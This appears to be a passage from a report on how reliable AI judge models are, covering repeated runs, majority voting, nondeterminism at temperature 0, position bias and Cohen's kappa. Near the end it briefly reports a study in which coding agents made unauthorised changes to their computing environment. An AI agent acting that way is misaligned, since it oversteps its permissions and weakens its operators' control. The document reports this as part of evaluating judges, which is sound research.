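| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge, but it gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. In the other cases, at most one of the three pairs of runs could match, so two runs agreed, on average, at most about 74% of the time.

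Consistency also depended on the criterion. When the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen 3 were quite consistent on coherence and factual accuracy, but all three judges had low alphas for fluency. Alpha also falls when the items are alike, as they would be if nearly every summary was fluent, so the low alphas may not mean that the fluency scores varied more between runs.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried five runs on SummaC, and up to ten in early tests, and found no significant change in alpha. Alpha estimates how well single runs agree, so extra runs make the estimate more precise but don't raise it. The lack of change therefore doesn't mean that three runs are enough.

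What does improve is the average of several runs. If ρ is the reliability of one run, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k runs:

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Qwen 3's alpha of 0.563 on MT-Bench would rise to about 0.79 if three runs were averaged and 0.87 if five were. The formula is meant for numerical scores, so these figures are only approximate for verdicts such as "first", "second" and "tie".

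The share of items that get identical verdicts in every run falls as the number of runs increases. If a judge returns "yes" for a passage 80% of the time, the chance that all its verdicts match is 52% over three runs but only 11% over ten. Two studies' shares of "fully consistent" items are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same number of runs.

### How many runs a majority vote needs

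When the judge says yes to a passage 80% of the time, a majority vote over three runs comes out as yes if at least two of them do. The probability is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

With five runs it is 0.942. The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks when the judge's preference is weaker.

| Share of single runs that give the usual verdict | Vote of 3 runs | Vote of 5 runs | Vote of 11 runs |
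|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 65% | 72% | 76% | 85% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% |

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured the consistency of two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For each of 29 questions, each model compared two answers of deliberately similar quality 50 times at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the judge's most common verdict for that question. Yagubyan then drew smaller random sets of runs and checked how often their majority verdict matched that of all 50.

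A single run matched it 86.6% of the time. Three runs reached about 90%, and reaching 95% took 11. These averages combine two different groups of questions. On the 14 where the judges rarely changed their verdicts, three runs were enough for 95%. The other 15 needed 15 runs to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%.

Some of this disagreement probably isn't random. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, which is good practice for reducing position bias but makes a judge look less consistent. A judge that always picked the answer shown first would split its votes evenly between the two answers, even though its choices weren't random. Running each order the same number of times and reporting the orders separately would have separated position bias from randomness.

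Judging every passage 11 times would be wasteful when half need only one or three runs. Yagubyan suggests starting with 5 to 10 runs and adding more for ambiguous items. The starting number shouldn't be much lower, because a judge that is evenly split on a passage still gives three identical verdicts a quarter of the time. If a passage remains close to an even split, reporting it as "undecided" is more informative than reporting the winner of a 50-run vote.

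### Why verdicts vary at temperature 0

An obvious way to stop a judge from changing its verdict is to turn off the randomness. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word or word piece a score z. The temperature T determines how these scores become probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

If "yes" and "no" are the only options and "yes" scores one point higher, the judge writes "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the option with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same output, but with most commercial models the output sometimes varies.

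Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1230 + 4) + 4 gives 1230, because rounding removes each 4, while 1230 + (4 + 4) gives 1240.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects how the software groups its additions, so the judge's scores z can change slightly depending on how many other people are using the model.

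Thinking Machines repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results every time. It therefore rejects another common explanation, that the chip's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, as the main cause.

Tiny rounding differences change a judge's next word only when two words are almost equally likely. But a judge that reasons before its verdict may write hundreds of words, and a single different word can change the rest of the reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes this effect in reasoning models, where changing the batch size or the number or type of chips altered the answers.

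In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judge models on Google's cloud platform each judge the same texts ten times, to measure how much their verdicts still varied at a temperature of 0 with the order of the answers fixed. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, verdicts differed between two runs 4.9% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet's rate reached 9.7% on another benchmark. Ayyagari did not prevent the platform from returning stored answers, so Haiku may be less stable than it looks.

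The variation was concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini changed its verdict at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of all comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. This disagreement rate was similar for all four judges (34% to 40% on Arena-Hard), so they differed mainly in how many comparisons had verdicts that changed between runs.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Yagubyan's. Ayyagari counted pairs of runs that disagree, while Yagubyan counted runs that went against the most common verdict. For a verdict that comes up 80% of the time, the first method gives 32% and the second gives 20%.

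By Yagubyan's measure, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, but position bias could also explain some of them. One question still had a flip rate of 50%, as expected from a judge that always favours the same position when the order is shuffled.

### Repeatable verdicts can hide close calls

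Researchers can eliminate the variation by running an open model on their own machine. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, ran three small open judges 100 times per question at five temperatures. At temperature 0, every run gave the same output. They call this "fixed randomness" and argue that it doesn't make a judge reliable, because a single output may still be misleading.

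Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's point is sound, although it depends on when the judge gives its verdict. They asked for the letter of the best answer before the explanation. In that order, a judge at a temperature of 0 gives its most probable letter, which would usually also win a vote over many runs at a temperature of 1. The verdict therefore isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't show whether the judge's preference was 51% or 99%.

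If the judge reasons before giving a verdict, a temperature of 0 produces only one line of reasoning. Most of the other lines it could have taken might lead to the opposite verdict, and a vote over several runs at a higher temperature would reveal this.

*Rating Roulette* offers some evidence that voting works better. The table compares the judges' SummaC verdicts with human labels, using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries.

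| Judge | Average single run (standard deviation) | Majority of three runs | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% (2.06) | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% (0.50) | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79.4% (0.32) | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier have only weak evidence for their conclusion that turning sampling off makes judges worse, because each result without sampling is within one standard deviation of the average single run. Voting has a clearer advantage, as the majority was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than the average single run for all three judges, though it took three times the compute.

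### More runs or more prompts

A researcher who wants a candidate's average score has less reason to repeat the judging. Suppose the judge scores one text for each of n prompts, k times per text. The variance of the average score is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk).

Here σ_b², the between-prompt variance, measures how much the texts' long-run average scores differ from prompt to prompt. σ_w², the within-prompt variance, measures how much the judge's repeated scores for the same text differ. Adding runs shrinks only the second term, while adding prompts shrinks both.

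If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 between prompts and 0.4 within them, the mean over 32 prompts and one run has a variance of 0.64/32 + 0.16/32 = 0.025, so its standard error is 0.158. Judging every text three times takes 96 judgements and lowers the standard error only to 0.147. Judging 64 prompts once takes 64 judgements and lowers it to 0.112.

Repeated runs help more when the judge is noisier. When Yagubyan's two judges scored single answers from 1 to 10, 44.7% of the variance in their scores came from repeated scoring of the same answer, with a standard deviation of about 0.60. The published shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.67 between prompts. With 32 prompts, each judged once, the standard error is again 0.158. Three runs reduce it to 0.133, a larger gain than before, but judging 64 prompts once reduces it further, to 0.112. Doubling the prompts beats tripling the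 runs unless the within-prompt variance is more than three times the between-prompt variance.

New prompts may cost more than new runs, since someone has to write them and the candidate has to answer them. If a new prompt with its text costs c times as much as one judgement, the best number of runs for a fixed budget is

k = √(c σ_w²/σ_b²).

With c = 16, this gives two runs for the first pair of standard deviations and three or four for Yagubyan's judges. If prompts cost almost nothing, one run per prompt is best.

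A researcher comparing two candidates should calculate both variances from the difference between their scores on each prompt. A hard prompt lowers both scores, and taking the difference removes that shared effect.

Ayyagari tested the trade-off on real rankings of ten models by drawing thousands of random sets of prompts and runs. A pair of neighbouring models counted as resolved if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in at least 95% of the draws. In Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking, varying only the runs left three of the nine pairs unresolved, while varying only the prompts, or both, left six.

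Ayyagari repeated this for seven combinations of judge and benchmark. In six of them, the judge's randomness added no unresolved pairs to those already caused by the choice of prompts, and in the seventh it added one. This is good evidence that adding prompts would improve these rankings more than adding runs. A single run can still give an unstable ranking, though. The top three models in Claude Sonnet 4.5's rankings differed in more than half of the pairs of runs, because several candidates were nearly tied.

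When a judge is rerun, flips in opposite directions cancel, so a model's total number of wins changes less than the number of flipped verdicts suggests. With the flip rates Yagubyan reports for stable and unstable questions, a model's wins on a 100-question benchmark would typically vary by only about three from run to run. That could reverse a 51–49 result but would rarely reverse 60–40. Yagubyan therefore overstates the effect on the total in warning that a 13.6% flip rate would make about 14 of the 100 verdicts wrong in each run, enough to reverse close rankings.

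Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for any published leaderboard, which is a reasonable way to show readers how noisy the judge is. But his results suggest that spending most of the money on prompts would give a more precise ranking.

The candidates' texts stayed the same throughout his study. Generating new texts would add a third term to the variance, σ_g²/(nm), where m is the number of texts per prompt and σ_g² measures how much the quality of a candidate's texts varies for the same prompt. The judge's term would become σ_w²/(nmk). With one text per prompt, σ_g² is counted as part of the between-prompt variance.

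### Rewording the rubric

Adding more prompts or runs can't show whether a result depends on the wording of the rubric. Yagubyan tested this on ten of the questions, using two judging prompts meant to be equivalent. One began "You are an impartial judge", and the other asked for "a fair and unbiased evaluator". Each judge compared every pair of answers 20 times with each prompt. The majority verdict differed between the two prompts in 5 of 20 cases.

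With so few cases, a quarter is a rough estimate, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. The second prompt also gave step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the phrasing. When the judge's answers to a question are split almost evenly, the majority could also change between two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt, though this would probably explain only one or two of the five changes. A second set of 20 runs with the original prompt would have shown how many majorities change when the prompt stays the same.

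Stanford AIMS Lab's formula for scores from several raters also applies to several wordings. If some wordings favour one candidate over another and this effect has variance σ_v², using v wordings adds σ_v²/v to the variance of the candidate's score. This term doesn't depend on the number of prompts, so with one wording it is as large for 10,000 prompts as for 100.

For the workshop passages, the researcher could write three versions of the tone question and use each for one of three runs. This costs no more than running one version three times. The average then covers some of the variation from wording, but a disagreement between runs could come from the wording or from chance variation in the judge. Judging a small sample several times with each version first would make such disagreements easier to interpret. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) built a tool for RAND, *Judge Reliability Harness*,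 that automates stress tests of a judge and its rubric.

Ayyagari had the judges score answers to MT-Bench's follow-up questions without showing them the first question or answer, although some follow-ups included instructions like "revise your previous answer". Gemini's repeated scores varied about twice as much on the follow-ups as on the first questions. High variation can therefore be a sign that the prompt lacks information, in which case supplying the missing context would be better than taking a vote.

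### What voting cannot fix

A majority vote makes the judge's most common verdict more likely, whether or not that verdict is right. If a judge wrongly accepts a self-pitying passage 80% of the time, a five-run vote will accept it 94% of the time.

Suppose the judge has an 80% chance of giving the right verdict on 70 of the 100 passages, and an 80% chance of giving the wrong one on the other 30. On average, a single run gets 62 passages right and a five-run vote gets about 68 right. More runs would not bring the average above 70. On the 30 difficult passages, the vote gets about two right, compared with six for a single run. A consistent position bias is one example of an error that voting can reinforce.

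*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, a September 2026 study, shows how large the gap between consistency and accuracy can be. Two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 300 short responses from 0 to 100, three times each with the same rubric. Nine people also scored the responses.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
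| Average error in the judge's favourable direction | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |
| Correlation on writing tasks only | 0.156 | 0.132 |

Llama was the more consistent judge, but it agreed less with people and its scores were much too high. More runs would hardly have helped either judge, since each judge's runs were already almost identical. On the 60 writing responses, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

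Disagreement among the human raters can't explain this. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, which is very high for a task that includes writing and suggests that the responses differed in obvious ways. The responses came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, and both judges are old and small, so the exact correlations are weak evidence about a frontier judge.

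Using several different judges doesn't solve the problem if they all fill a gap in the rubric the same way. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three examiners and 26 judge models graded 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. The official grading rules didn't specify how to mark an answer that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

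Of the 26 judges, 22 scored in or near the two examiners' range, and none consistently matched the third examiner. The evidence is only a few answers to one question, and the majority's reading may well be the better one. But a vote among these judges would have made the higher mark look settled even though qualified examiners disagreed about it. Adding a sentence to the grading rules that states how many points to deduct for a missing citation would resolve the disagreement better than more votes.

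## Cohen's kappa in a study of 21 judge models

A judge model can give the same verdicts on every run and still disagree with people. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. In June 2026, Norman and colleagues published kappas for 21 judge models, based on about 541,000 judgements, and concluded that raw agreement makes judges look much better than they are. Kappa is usually more informative, but their main example is a judge with 85% raw agreement and a kappa of only 0.48, and that gap is probably due more to how ties were handled than to chance agreement.

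### Results on three benchmarks

Each judge compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labeled with human preferences. JudgeBench has 350 pairs on subjects such as mathematics and coding, labeled for objective correctness. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. The table gives kappas for nine of the judges.

| Judge (release) | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
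|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 |
| Qwen 3 8B (April 2025) | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
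| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 |
| Range for all 21 judges | 0.376 to 0.511 | 0.271 to 0.875 | 0.616 to 0.898 |

The oldest of the 21 judge models came out in April 2024 and the newest in March 2026. Developers have since replaced the frontier models among them, so a current judge might score higher.

General capability made a large difference on JudgeBench, where OpenAI's main models improved from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606 over two years. On MT-Bench the same three models scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. The newer models were better at working out which answer was correct, but their agreement with people's preferences barely rose. Judging tone is more like having a preference than checking an answer, so this is a reason not to choose a judge for the workshop passages by general ability alone. It isn't strong evidence, because MT-Bench's voters disagreed with each other,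 which limits how well any judge can agree with them, and GPT-4 was already close to that limit.

The comparison may also be unfair to some models. To keep conditions similar, Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the reasoning of seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model from August 2025, scored 0.687 on JudgeBench, higher than GPT-5.4. It wasn't among the seven, and may have done better because it could still reason.

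Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. (The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but it is 15 according to the published kappas.) The JudgeBench and RewardBench rankings correlate at 0.89, while MT-Bench's ranking correlates with each of them at only about 0.5. Norman and colleagues' conclusion that a judge's rank on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on others is therefore too broad. MT-Bench differs from the other two partly because its kappas are so close together that Llama, in 5th place, is only 0.035 ahead of the judge in 17th.

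### Why 85% agreement came with a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues explain the low kappa by chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three labels: first answer, second answer and tie. But with chance agreement of one third, 85% raw agreement gives

κ = (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775.

For kappa to be 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 0.71. Two raters who use the labels at similar rates would reach that only if each gave one label to more than 80% of the comparisons.

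The raw agreement and kappa figures probably cover different comparisons, since raw agreement leaves out those the human called a tie and kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement over all three labels. This is close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found between GPT-4 and people in the original 2023 MT-Bench study with ties included. Agreement was 85% with ties excluded.

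A judge that avoids ties would produce this pattern. Suppose people call a tie in a quarter of the comparisons and divide the rest evenly between the two positions, while the judge never calls a tie and matches people on 80% of the comparisons they didn't call a tie. Overall agreement is then 60%, chance agreement is 37.5%, and kappa is 0.36. The published figures offer some support for this explanation. Krippendorff's alpha falls below kappa when two raters use the labels at different rates, and on MT-Bench it is lower than kappa for all 21 judges. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the two measures are identical.

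At a kappa of 0.48, the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues found that pairs of people agreed 63% and 67% of the time, which corresponds to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.50 if chance agreement is one third.

Norman and colleagues also state that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but the opposite is true. If both raters use the labels at the same rates, chance agreement is the sum of the squared label frequencies, which is smallest when all labels are equally common. With k equally common labels and raw agreement a,

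κ = (ka − 1) / (k − 1), and a − κ = (1 − a) / (k − 1).

With two balanced labels and raw agreement a, kappa is 2a − 1, so the gap between raw agreement and kappa is 1 − a, the share of disagreements. With three balanced labels, the gap is half as large. At 85% agreement, chance alone should account for a gap of 15 points with two labels and 7.5 points with three. The gaps on MT-Bench averaged 38.6 points.

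RewardBench fits the formula fairly well. For GPT-5.4-mini's raw agreement of 90.1%, the formula gives a kappa of 0.802, and the reported value is 0.798. The gap between raw agreement and kappa is mostly the judge's error rate, and it ranges from about 6 points for the best judges to 21 for the worst. The researchers' statement that the gap depends on the benchmark and not on the judge is therefore wrong, at least for RewardBench.

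JudgeBench has a problem similar to MT-Bench's. Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher raw agreement there than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). This reversal can't happen with two balanced labels if both measures cover the same comparisons. Anyone who reports both measures should calculate them from the same items and publish the label counts so that readers can check them.

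### Consistent judges with position bias

Norman and colleagues also ran 17 of the judges three to five times on the same items. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent across runs on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 0.988. These two also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges, which could not have been detected from repeated runs alone.

The researchers had each pair of answers judged in both orders. They define position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer in the first position. This bias was 0.192 for Qwen. Within the Gemini family, it was 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

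The size of these biases is uncertain. If every comparison has a winner, a bias defined this way can't exceed half the share of pairs whose winner changes when the answers are swapped. That share was 18.9% for Qwen and 12.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would limit their biases to about 0.09 and 0.06. Ties or a different sample might explain the mismatch with the reported biases. Either way, Qwen clearly has a problem, because its choice changed with the order of the answers in 36.7% of the harder JudgeBench pairs.

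Ordinary randomness can also change a judge's choice when the order is swapped. MiniMax M2.7 changed its choice 18.1% of the time on MT-Bench, almost as often as Qwen did, but its position bias was only 0.020 and its self-agreement was lower, at 0.888. Its changes seem to have come more from instability than from bias, so repeated runs would help it more than they would help Qwen.

The study also found that judges hardly favour long answers any more. The correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in answer length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges and below 0.005 for 17 of them. Correlations this small are surprising, since chance alone would typically produce values of 0.01 to 0.02 with 2,391 comparisons. If the calculation didn't account for the swapped order of the answers, the two orders could have cancelled out a real effect.

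From these results the researchers derive a five-step "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol":

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Judge every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with stored answers turned off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
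5. If self-agreement is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These are sensible checks for a judge that compares pairs. A judge that scores the workshop passages one at a time has no such position bias to measure. None of the three benchmarks is about tone, so a validation set from the task itself would be more useful than two public benchmarks. The protocol also doesn't require label counts, a confidence interval or the agreement between people, and kappa is hard to interpret without them.

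### When one label is rare

Label counts matter most when nearly every item gets the same label. Suppose the judge and a human both say yes to 91 of the 100 workshop passages, both say no to one, and disagree on eight, four in each direction. Raw agreement is 92%. Each rater says yes to 95 passages, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and

κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16.

With balanced labels, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write bug-finding programs, provides a real example. Its judge matched the majority of three annotators on 556 of 600 items, or 92.7%. The judge gave 334 positive labels and the annotators 332, so chance agreement was only 0.506 and kappa was 0.852.

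The kappa of 0.16 partly reflects real disagreement between the judge and the human. The judge caught only one of the five passages the human rejected, which matters to anyone who uses the judge to find passages with the wrong tone. But five passages are too few to show how often the judge would catch a bad one.

RewardBench is the extreme case because its standard set-up always puts the better answer first, which makes the correct label the same for every pair. Chance agreement then equals raw agreement, and kappa is 0 for every judge, however good. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomising the order of the answers.

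Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* when they checked judges of AI coding agents. Three people read 200 agent logs and marked, among other things, whether the agent had made unauthorised changes to its computing environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the majority on 98% of the logs, but its kappa was −0.01. With only four disagreements in 200 logs, kappa can be that low only if the judge and the majority never flagged the same log.

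Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas largely to the rarity of violations, which pushes chance agreement close to 1. That is true, but the judge also missed every violation that people found. A judge that flagged nothing would have had about the same raw agreement, so neither kappa nor raw agreement shows that Claude can detect a violation.

Gemini 3 Flash, the judge used for the study's main results, also had a kappa of −0.01 on this question, with 92.5% agreement. The researchers still use its verdicts to report that one agent compromised its environment in 53% of system tasks. If violations are that common in system tasks, a validation sample with more system tasks would have included enough violations to test the judge.

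Rare labels don't explain all of the low kappas. On whether agents had read the right files, Gemini's kappa was 0.85, so the question was answerable. Claude's kappa was 0.08, even though Claude agreed with people on 85% of the logs. Based on Gemini's figures, about one log in seven had the less common label, so a judge that always gave the more common label would have agreed with people about 86% of the time, slightly more often than Claude did.

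Kappa can also be high for a very rare label. In a worked example from *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025), two annotators looked for the main claims among 667 sentences of a scientific paper. Both marked the same four sentences, they disagreed on three, and both left the other 660 unmarked, for a kappa of 0.72. This estimate is fragile, because kappa would have dropped to about 0.60 if one annotator had not marked one of those four sentences.

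The best remedy is to include more of the rare cases in the validation set. For the workshop passages, the researcher could add passages that the judge rejected and some obviously maudlin ones. Kappa would then describe this enriched sample, which is another reason to report the judge's two error rates as well.

### Scores from 1 to 5

Weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, is

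κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), where w_ij = (i − j)² for quadratic weights.

O_ij is the share of texts that the judge scores i and the human scores j. E_ij is the share expected by chance, which is the share of texts the judge scores i multiplied by the share the human scores j.

Suppose two raters score 100 passages from 1 to 5, and each rater gives each score to 20 passages. They agree on 60 passages and are one point apart on the other 40. Plain kappa is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The average squared difference is 0.4, compared with 4 expected by chance, so quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.9. If one rater gave a 1 and the other a 5 in all 40 disagreements, plain kappa would still be 0.5, but the average squared difference would be 6.4 and weighted kappa would be −0.6.

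With quadratic weights, the formula can also be written as

κ_w = 2 s_jh / (s_j² + s_h² + (m_j − m_h)²),

where m_j and m_h are the judge's and the human's average scores, s_j² and s_h² are the variances of their scores, and s_jh is their covariance. This version shows how leniency lowers weighted kappa. If both raters' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.8, kappa is 0.8 when the averages match. If the judge scores everything 0.7 points higher, kappa falls to 0.64, although the correlation doesn't change.

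Quadratic weights can also hide poor agreement in the middle of the scale. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026), a judge rated from 1 to 5 how severely a model's position had collapsed over a conversation. On the same labels, kappa was 0.80 without weights, 0.92 with linear weights and 0.97 with quadratic weights. But the human reviewer disagreed with 15 of the 19 ratings of 4, which the judge seems to have used as a default for unclear cases. Most ratings were at the ends of the scale, where agreement was 97% or 98%. The reviewer also appears to have corrected the judge's ratings instead of scoring the conversations independently, which tends to raise agreement.

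For the workshop passages, the difference between restrained grief and slightly sentimental grief lies in the middle of the scale, so the researcher should look at the full table of scores as well as weighted kappa.

The choice of measure depends on the type of score and what the researcher wants to know. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found that researchers commonly use kappa or the intraclass correlation for categories and ordered ratings, and Pearson or Spearman correlations for continuous scores.

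| What the researcher has or wants | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Yes/no labels from two raters | Cohen's kappa, with the error rate for each label |
| Scores from 1 to 5 from two raters | Quadratic weighted kappa |
| Several raters, or some missing labels | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Scores averaged over several raters or runs | Intraclass correlation for absolute agreement |
| Only the order of the candidate models | Spearman or Kendall correlation |

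For two raters, quadratic weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement usually give nearly the same value. The intraclass correlation is more useful when the final score is an average, because it can also estimate the reliability of that average. Krippendorff's alpha needs a definition of distance that suits the scale. The "interval" version weights disagreements by their squared size, as quadratic weighted kappa does.

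*T1-Bench* (2026) used this version for people's ratings of 60 conversations with AI agents and found an alpha of 0.687 for coherence. For the judge, it reports a Spearman correlation of 0.457 with the average human rating and calls the agreement "moderate yet reliable". The two numbers aren't directly comparable, but a reliability of 0.687 would allow a correlation of about √0.687 ≈ 0.83 with one person's ratings, and more with an average, which is well above the judge's 0.457.

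A judge with a mediocre kappa may still put candidates in the right order. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro et al., 2025) collected 42 sets of labels from models dating from 2024 or earlier, which rated how relevant passages were to search queries on a four-point scale. Many of the judges ranked the search systems consistently even though some were stricter than others. Strictness lowers kappa but doesn't change the ranking if it affects every system equally. Checking whether a particular passage meets its brief still requires agreement on the individual labels.

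### Confidence intervals

Researchers often estimate the uncertainty of a kappa by resampling, or bootstrapping. For 100 passages, a program draws 100 at random with replacement, so some appear twice or more and others not at all. It calculates kappa for this sample and repeats the process 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this method in *SCICONVBENCH* on 80 conversations in which a model had to clarify a scientific task. Three judges each agreed with the human annotations 87.5% of the time on whether the model had resolved the task.

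| Judge | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.40 to 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.45 to 0.83 |

Each of the three judges made ten errors. Their kappas differ because they gave the two labels at different rates. The intervals are far too wide to show which judge is better.

Norman and colleagues report their kappas without confidence intervals. By the usual approximation, the margin of error is about 0.03 on MT-Bench and 0.08 for a middling judge on JudgeBench. This makes the order of most neighbouring judges uncertain, but not the gap between the best and worst. Because all the judges scored the same items, intervals for the difference between two judges would be somewhat narrower than these margins suggest.

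The margin for MT-Bench is probably too small because the 2,391 comparisons come from only 80 questions, and a judge that misunderstands one question may get many of that question's comparisons wrong. In such cases the program should resample whole questions, with all their comparisons, instead of single items. The same applies if several workshop passages answer the same brief.

### Verbal labels and agreement between people

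The usual labels for kappa values come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called their divisions arbitrary. Besides "moderate" and "substantial", the labels are "slight" (up to 0.20), "fair" (0.21 to 0.40) and "almost perfect" (above 0.80). The interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the previous table runs from "fair" to "almost perfect".

The labels also don't account for how common each answer is. If a judge recognises 90% of good passages and 90% of bad ones, its kappa still depends on the share of passages that are bad.

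| Share of bad passages | Raw agreement | Kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | Substantial |
| 10% | 90% | 0.59 | Moderate |
| 2% | 90% | 0.24 | Fair |

Agreement between people on the same items is a better standard, because rare labels and unclear criteria affect people too. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) applied this standard to 54 judges. Three experts compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and scored each 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.801.

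The researchers first dropped 18 judges whose scores had a correlation below 0.80 with the average human score. They then required a judge's kappa to be no more than one standard deviation below the human average, because a judge can correlate well with people while scoring everything too low. In their example, a judge that scores 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. Nine of the remaining 36 judges failed this second test.

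Han and colleagues call 23 of the 27 successful judges "human-like" and the other four, which scored more than one standard deviation above the human average, "super-consistent". These categories are fragile because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people. The highest kappa was 0.813, barely above the human figure of 0.801, and as with GPT-4 on MT-Bench, this doesn't mean the judge is better than the experts.

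Other studies make the same comparison on a smaller scale. *DeepSurvey* (2026) used a judge to assess automatically written surveys of research. The researchers also replaced one expert on the human panel with the judge, which lowered the panel's Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) only from 0.658 to 0.640. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), people and a judge marked whether models had held or given up a position under attack. The table compares both studies with *EUDAIMONIA*, the benchmark of undesirable behaviour.

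| Study | Kappa between judge and people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *DeepSurvey* | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| *Beyond Social Pressure* | 0.41 to 0.47 | 0.40 |

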